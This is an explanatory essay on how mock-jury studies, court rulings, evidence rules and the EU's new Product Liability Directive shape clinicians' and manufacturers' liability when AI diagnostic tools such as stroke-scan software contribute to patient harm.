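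The increase to 72.9% has some justification, though it may look unfair because the radiologist made the same mistake each time. A correct warning gives a radiologist more reason to look again. But jurors judge her knowing that the warning was correct, which she didn't know at the time. If the software often raised false alarms, ignoring this warning might have been reasonable.

Telling participants the AI's error rates made them more sympathetic to the radiologist. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, the share siding with the patient fell from half to a third if participants learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong. Knowing the error rates also made participants less likely to hold it against the radiologist for disagreeing with the AI. This is the clearest experimental evidence here that some kind of explanation can help a doctor in court, but the explanation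 was system documentation, and participants didn't learn why the AI had reached its answer.

A follow-up by the same team varied the radiologist's workflow. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026), 282 participants read about a radiologist who had missed a bleed that AI had found. In one version, she read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, she read it both before and after seeing the result. The abstract, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, reports that 74.7% sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, and 52.9% when she had read it twice.

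The experiment can't separate the effect of the second look from that of the radiologist forming her own opinion first, since either would make her seem more careful. Reading every scan twice also takes time, and AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that nobody knows whether double reading would reduce liability when the AI misses the abnormality.

These percentages can replace the invented losses in the break-even model if we assume that the clinician's loss is proportional to her chance of losing the case. Her loss is then 50 for following a wrong suggestion and 72.9 for rejecting a right one, so following is safer when the suggestion is more than about 41% likely to be right. If she reads the scan twice, the loss for rejecting a right suggestion falls to 52.9, and the break-even point rises to about 49%. A second reading would therefore remove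 most of the legal pressure to agree with the software. This estimate is rough because it combines two experiments and uses a single invented case.

None of the experiments reproduced a trial in which jurors hear rival experts and discuss the case. Tobia and colleagues point out that many malpractice cases settle, although lawyers negotiate with a likely verdict in mind. In England, judges normally decide these claims without a jury, so the experiments are less relevant there.

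### Does an explanation change who gets the blame?

The mock-jury experiments varied the AI's advice, whether the doctor agreed with it, what jurors knew about the AI's error rates, and how often the radiologist read the scan. They didn't compare a doctor who saw an explanation with one who didn't, and the closest evidence on that question comes from research involving mushrooms.

In *Moral reasoning in a digital age*, Mara, Leichtmann and colleagues (2024) asked 410 people to judge from photographs whether mushrooms were edible, with help from an AI app. About half saw only the app's answer. The others also saw a heat map and similar pictures from the training data. Everyone then imagined that they had trusted the app and given a friend a poisonous mushroom, and rated from 1 to 7 how much they blamed the app and themselves.

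People who had seen explanations blamed the app less (3.72 on average, compared with 4.15). They blamed themselves slightly more (5.53 compared with 5.34), but that difference could be due to chance. If jurors reacted the same way, an explanation would make it harder for a doctor to shift the blame to the manufacturer, as Wei and colleagues assume.

A second study of 501 people didn't reproduce this result. It tested three kinds of explanation separately, and none significantly changed how much people blamed the app or themselves. People blamed themselves somewhat more if they thought they could have recognised the mistake, which suggests that an explanation may matter only if it makes the error look avoidable. But the correlation was weak (0.17), and people judging their own imaginary mistake may think differently from jurors judging a doctor's real one.

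### What have courts decided?

There is little case law on who is responsible when AI contributes to a patient's injury, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* (2026). One of the few relevant rulings involves software that classified test results as normal or abnormal.

In 2015 Joshua Sampson, aged 29, went to a clinic in Alabama for a heart check because his father had died with a congenital heart defect. The clinic ran tests and sent the measurements to a company called HeartWise, whose software generated a report that classed his heart ultrasound as normal. His mother testified that a nurse practitioner told him, in substance, that he had a clean bill of health. Sampson died less than three weeks later of a different congenital heart condition from his father's. One of the clinic's doctors said that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound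 images before his death.

In Justia's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* (2023), the Alabama Supreme Court rejected the negligence claim against HeartWise. The doctors were responsible for interpreting the scans, making a diagnosis and deciding whether to refer Sampson to a specialist. The court allowed the negligence claim against the doctors to continue only because the lower court had dismissed it without a request from them. It also revived a fraud claim over HeartWise's advertising. The court didn't decide whether the doctors had been negligent or whether an explanation would have helped them.

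Hogan Lovells attributes HeartWise's success to its licence agreement, which left final responsibility with the clinic. The agreement mattered, but Sampson's widow also neither alleged nor had evidence that the company had entered the data wrongly or used inaccurate rules. A developer whose software made a demonstrable mistake might find it harder to avoid liability. The ruling shows doctors that a vendor's contract may leave them responsible for the diagnosis.

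An explanation of the model's output would probably not have saved Sampson or protected his doctors. They would have learned from it that the measurements were within the normal range, which the report already implied. The family's cardiology expert criticised the clinic for using the programme at all, because it was designed to screen people in their fifties, not a 29-year-old with his family history. The doctors needed to know who the software was meant for and what its limited ultrasound could miss.

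English courts may soon face similar questions. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 article by Daniel Sokol reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

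## What evidence about an AI suggestion stands up in court?

Evidence that is strong on one question can be nearly worthless on another. In a negligence claim, a heat map that the clinician looked at is good evidence of what she knew, even if it misrepresented the model, because a careful colleague would have seen the same picture. In a claim against the software's manufacturer, a heat map that misrepresented the model could mislead the court about what the software did.

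### The missed bleed

Suppose software reports no bleed on a stroke patient's CT scan. The radiologist agrees, the patient gets a clot-dissolving drug, and he dies of a bleed that was visible on the scan. His widow sues for negligence.

| Evidence | What it can prove | How the radiologist might use it | How the widow might use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation on the screen | What the radiologist could see | It gave no sign of a problem | It included a warning that the patient had moved |
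| Log of the images, software version and result | What the software received and reported, and when | She opened the scan five minutes before the result arrived | She signed her report 20 seconds after the result arrived |
| System documentation | How reliable the software was for patients like him | It rarely missed a bleed | It missed far more on blurred scans, and the manual gave the figures |
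| Her own note from that night | The reasons she gave before anyone knew the outcome | She described what she had checked | She copied the software's wording |

The log may be the most useful piece of evidence. It can settle a dispute about what was on the screen, and it records the version and images needed to rerun the software properly. It can't show what the radiologist was thinking.

Error rates help the side whose figure better fits the patient. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 stroke patients have a bleed, and the software correctly reports "no bleed" for 855 of the other 900. On sharp scans it misses 4 of the 100 bleeds, so about one in 215 of its "no bleed" results is wrong. On blurred scans it misses 20, so about one in 44 is wrong. The radiologist's lawyer would quote the first figure. If the software had warned of blur, the widow's lawyer would quote the second and ask why nobody repeated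 the scan.

The radiologist's note carries weight because she wrote it before she knew the patient would die. A paragraph added after the patient collapsed would be worth much less, and electronic records usually store the time of each entry. The note's content also matters. "Agree with AI, no bleed" gives the court almost nothing to assess. "Some movement blur, checked the affected slices twice, no bleed seen" shows that she noticed the blur and rechecked the slices, and an expert can compare it with the scan. McCradden and Stedman (2024), in *Explaining decisions without explainability*, advise clinicians to record their reasons thoroughly, particularly when a decision could harm the patient. Berz also recommends recording how they came to accept, modify or set aside the AI's output.

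### Explanations produced for the trial

If nobody saved an explanation, an expert could produce one years later. It would be, at most, weak evidence of what the software did. It couldn't show what the radiologist knew, because she never saw it.

The vendor may have since updated the software. If the current version finds the bleed, that doesn't show that the old one should have, and a heat map from the current version doesn't explain the old one's output.

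Language models add a further problem because their output can vary between runs. Suppose an expert gives the original version of a model the original notes 100 times, and it warns of a bleed in 70 of the runs. The widow could argue that it probably warned the doctor too. That might help her in a civil case, where she only has to show that something is more likely than not. But the reruns can't show which words appeared on the screen that night, as one saved line of output would have. Berz adds that using a tool known to give inconsistent outputs could itself be negligent.

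Post-hoc methods also disagree with each other, which gives an expert room to choose. Suppose each of six methods has a 30% chance of highlighting the area that suits her client. If the methods were independent, the chance that at least one would do so is

$$1-0.7^6\approx 0.88$$

Real methods overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but a court should still ask how many methods she tried. An experiment that changes one input and reruns the saved model is more convincing because the other side can repeat it.

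### How US courts test expert evidence about AI

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. The side calling an expert must show that her evidence will probably help the jury, rests on sufficient facts and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. Judges often consider whether anyone has tested the method, how often it goes wrong and whether other specialists accept it. Judge Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts these rules, writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that Rule 702 already applies when an expert uses AI to reach her conclusion.

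An expert would have trouble defending a heat map under this test. She would have to show that she ran the right version of the model on the right images, and that her method reliably reveals what such a model uses. The other side could cite the chest X-ray study in which all eight heat-map methods failed at least one of the study's checks. Validation results are easier to defend because the expert only has to show that someone properly counted the model's errors on suitable patients.

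Reliability matters less if nobody is claiming that the output was correct. The radiologist is using the software as an expert if she offers the "no bleed" result to prove that the scan looked normal. But if she only wants to prove what was on her screen, she would mainly need to show that the record is genuine.

#### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply when AI output reaches the jury without an expert. A technician might read out a printed result without knowing whether the software is reliable. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin gives the example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the culprit, which no evidence rule squarely prevents.

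The proposed Rule 707 would close the gap by applying Rule 702's standards to such output. The first draft covered all "machine-generated" evidence, which most commenters thought too broad. The American Association for Justice was among them, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The committee's revised draft covers only artificial intelligence. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output, though a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The side offering the output would also have to give its opponent reasonable notice.

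The explanatory note that Furman published with the draft is the best guide to what the committee would want to see. It tells judges to consider:

- whether the training data represent the population involved in the case;
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances;
- what records the system keeps or deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce the output;
- whether independent evaluators and the other side can get access to it;
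- whether the other side knows enough about how and why it works.

According to the note, judges should usually find a process unreliable if nobody can explain it. But a party can overcome this presumption by having an expert describe how the system was trained and show, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low. Good system documentation could therefore make up for a missing model explanation.

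The proposed rule is not yet law. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules received more than 70 written comments and heard testimony at two hearings, according to its *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). The American Bar Association called the rule redundant, and Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports its opposition as emphatic. But the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar said that courts already face the problem, especially in criminal cases. In May 2026 the committee decided not to publish the revised draft for comment, and in June its parent committee sent the project back for more study.

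The committee then scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was needed at all, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are now "inching toward mothballing" the project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. Besides, most malpractice cases are in state courts, which have their own rules of evidence.

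### When the records are missing

A court may draw an adverse inference when a party should have kept or produced evidence and didn't. The classic English case is *Armory v Delamirie* (1722). A chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith didn't produce them in court, so the judge told the jury to assume they were of the best quality.

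Berz argues, mainly from two modern cases, that courts could treat missing AI records in a similar way. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co* (2010), the court judged the worker's evidence more generously and the employer's more sceptically because the employer had failed to carry out compulsory noise assessments. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012), the judge refused the claimant's request to draw an inference from a missing call log because nobody had a duty to keep it.

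*Keefe* would help the widow if the hospital had a duty to save the software's results and didn't. *Shawe-Lincoln* is less helpful to her than Berz suggests. It leaves open the possibility that a court could draw an inference from missing evidence in the right circumstances, but a hospital that had no duty to keep heat maps could cite it in its defence. Neither case reverses the burden of proof.

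The widow would therefore need to identify a duty to keep a record of the AI result. The AI Act will require hospitals in the EU to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, but that rule doesn't apply yet and won't bind hospitals in England. English law normally allows three years to bring an injury claim, so a hospital could comply with a similar rule and still have deleted the log before the claim is made. The hospital's general duty to keep medical records may be more useful, particularly if clinicians copy the AI result into the patient's file.

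She could also try *res ipsa loquitur*, a doctrine that lets a court infer negligence from the accident itself. Berz doubts it will often work for AI. Even good software sometimes misses a bleed, so one mistake doesn't prove carelessness. Control is also usually divided among the developer, hospital and clinician.

US federal courts apply a stricter test before presuming that lost electronic records were unfavourable. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can tell jurors to presume this only if the party that lost the records intended to deprive its opponent of them. If the hospital carelessly let a log expire after it should have expected a lawsuit, the judge can order measures to cure the harm to the widow's case, but cannot tell jurors to presume that the log was unfavourable.

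### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply national laws that implement a new Product Liability Directive. It expressly covers software and makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defective products, even if they took reasonable care. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive doesn't change the negligence rules for doctors, but a hospital that builds its own tool may count as a manufacturer.

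Article 9 requires the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds if the claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present complicated material in an understandable form.

Under Article 10, the claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the court must sometimes presume part of the case in her favour. For example, it presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence as ordered. It also presumes a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The directive's preamble gives machine learning as an example of such complexity and adds that claimants don't have to explain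 how an AI system works to show this difficulty. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

If a company first sold the stroke software in an EU country in 2027, the widow's claim against it might go as follows:

1. She gives the court the "no bleed" result and a report from an independent radiologist who can see the bleed. This should make her claim plausible.
2. The court orders the company to hand over its test results for blurred scans, complaints from other hospitals and any logs it has.
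3. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the software was defective. It can also presume that the defect caused the death, if such a death is typical of the defect.
4. If the company discloses everything but even experts can't establish why the software missed the bleed, she can still get a presumption by showing that a defect is likely.
5. The company can respond that the software performed as well as it had promised, or that the doctors gave the drug before the result arrived.

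The fourth step is the hardest for her, because even good software misses some bleeds. She would have a strong argument if the company had advertised that its software missed 4 bleeds in 100, but its own tests showed 20 in 100 on blurred scans. A heat map of her husband's scan would add little to that argument. She doesn't have to show that the radiologist was blameless, because his or her mistake wouldn't reduce what the company owes her.

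The claim could fail on timing, because the new rules cover only products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older software stays under the 1985 directive, which has no such presumptions, unless someone substantially modifies it. Berz cites the CJEU's 2017 vaccine ruling, *Sanofi Pasteur*, as support for helping claimants under those rules. The ruling lets judges infer a defect or causal link from serious, specific and consistent evidence, but forbids them to treat the link as automatically proved whenever certain facts are present.

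Patients also depend on their own country's legislature. They generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so if a government misses the deadline, judges can only interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows. The European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposed AI Liability Directive, which was meant to provide similar help with negligence claims against doctors and hospitals.

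### Does a legal defence need explainable AI?

McCradden and Stedman argue that clinicians can defend good decisions without an explanation of the AI's suggestion. They rely on the known weaknesses of post-hoc explanation methods and on the legal test of reasonableness, which covers everything the clinician could reasonably have known about the patient.

One example is a tool that predicts whether a patient can go home without returning to hospital within 48 hours. It gives the same prediction for two patients. One is well insured and lives near the hospital. The other lives in a rural area, has poor insurance and tends not to seek care. A wrong prediction is more dangerous for the second patient, so a court might expect the clinician to take more care with that discharge. The clinician's defence would rest on how they dealt with those circumstances, not on how the tool reached its prediction.

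This is persuasive, although an explanation could still help her. Without one, she might count the patient's rural address as a risk when the tool had already done so.

Their other example is a doctor who asks ChatGPT for possible diagnoses. They suggest considering what a doctor in a similar position would do without ChatGPT, and what other evidence supports the decision. This would help catch invented diagnoses. It is less useful when ChatGPT correctly suggests a rare disease that most doctors would have missed, though a confirming test would usually solve the problem.

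Supporters of explainability make a stronger case when they focus on the doctor's own reasons. An author quoted by Blackman and Veerapen rejects the usual comparison between unexplained AI and drugs such as lithium. A doctor may not know how lithium works, but she knows which facts led her to prescribe it to this patient. She may not know which facts led to an unexplained AI suggestion.

Blackman and Veerapen answer that many such arguments rest on confusing the use of unexplainable AI with letting it make the decision or relying on it alone. They compare AI with clinical practice guidelines and argue that a lack of explainability does not prevent a clinician from exercising due diligence. That seems right for a radiologist who studies the scan herself. It is much less convincing when the people responsible almost always do what the software recommends, because they may then have no reasons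 of their own to defend.

Fraser, Simcock and Snoswell (2022) argue in *AI Opacity and Explainability in Tort Litigation* that opacity hinders injured claimants because they have to prove how the harm happened. They propose combining expert evidence, court procedure and explanation methods, with explanations tailored to the facts the claimant must prove. This doesn't really contradict McCradden and Stedman, because a doctor may be able to defend her decision without an explanation of the model, even though the model's opacity makes it harder for the patient to prove what went wrong.

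Patients' lawyers also have less access to the systems. Mansi, Karusala and Riedl (2025) point out in *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* that these lawyers may need proprietary information about the model and its data, and may not be able to interpret it if they get it. In the UnitedHealth lawsuit, for example, the judge refused to order disclosure of nH Predict's source code and data. Mansi and colleagues also cite research in which judges did not find counterfactual explanations intuitive.

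*Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Systems for Healthcare Delivery* (Mansi and Riedl, 2025) collects 12 US lawsuits and 19 other reports of harm. Eleven of the lawsuits involved AI that affected clinical decisions. The collection isn't a complete count, and it includes insurers that used AI to deny care. Mansi and Riedl conclude that patients and their lawyers, not only doctors, need explanations they can use.

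### What physicians worry about writing down

Doctors can follow advice to document everything only if they know what to write. In *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, Mansi and Riedl (2025) interviewed ten physicians, from residents still in training to experienced clinicians. Each imagined choosing a patient's drug dose using an AI recommendation and its explanation. The interviewers didn't ask directly about the law, so the physicians raised their legal worries themselves.

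Each physician imagined choosing a patient's drug dose with the help of an AI recommendation and its explanation. The interviewers didn't ask directly about the law, so the physicians raised their legal worries themselves.

One clinician feared that a record of accepting or rejecting an AI recommendation could come up in a lawsuit. If she rejected it because it didn't match the guidelines, a lawyer might ask which guidelines she meant and how well she knew them. Another said that consulting a specialist has to go in the record, but had no good plan for documenting decisions about an AI recommendation. A third felt much more comfortable prescribing a drug after documenting a specialist's view. It is unclear whether an AI's view would be as reassuring.

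The physicians also treated everything on the screen as the explanation, including the patient's record, colleagues' notes and medical references. A log that saved only the box labelled "explanation" would omit much of what they relied on, so a court might need a record of the whole screen to reconstruct a decision.

Most of the ten physicians interviewed said that they would disregard the AI if it disagreed with them, because following it might expose them to more liability. The mock-jury studies suggest that this could backfire when the AI is right. Ten interviews are too few to show how common the attitude is, and the physicians were describing an imaginary system. If a doctor rejects a recommendation and leaves it out of her notes, it may still come up in court. The software's log could show that she saw it, and she would have no record of why she disagreed.
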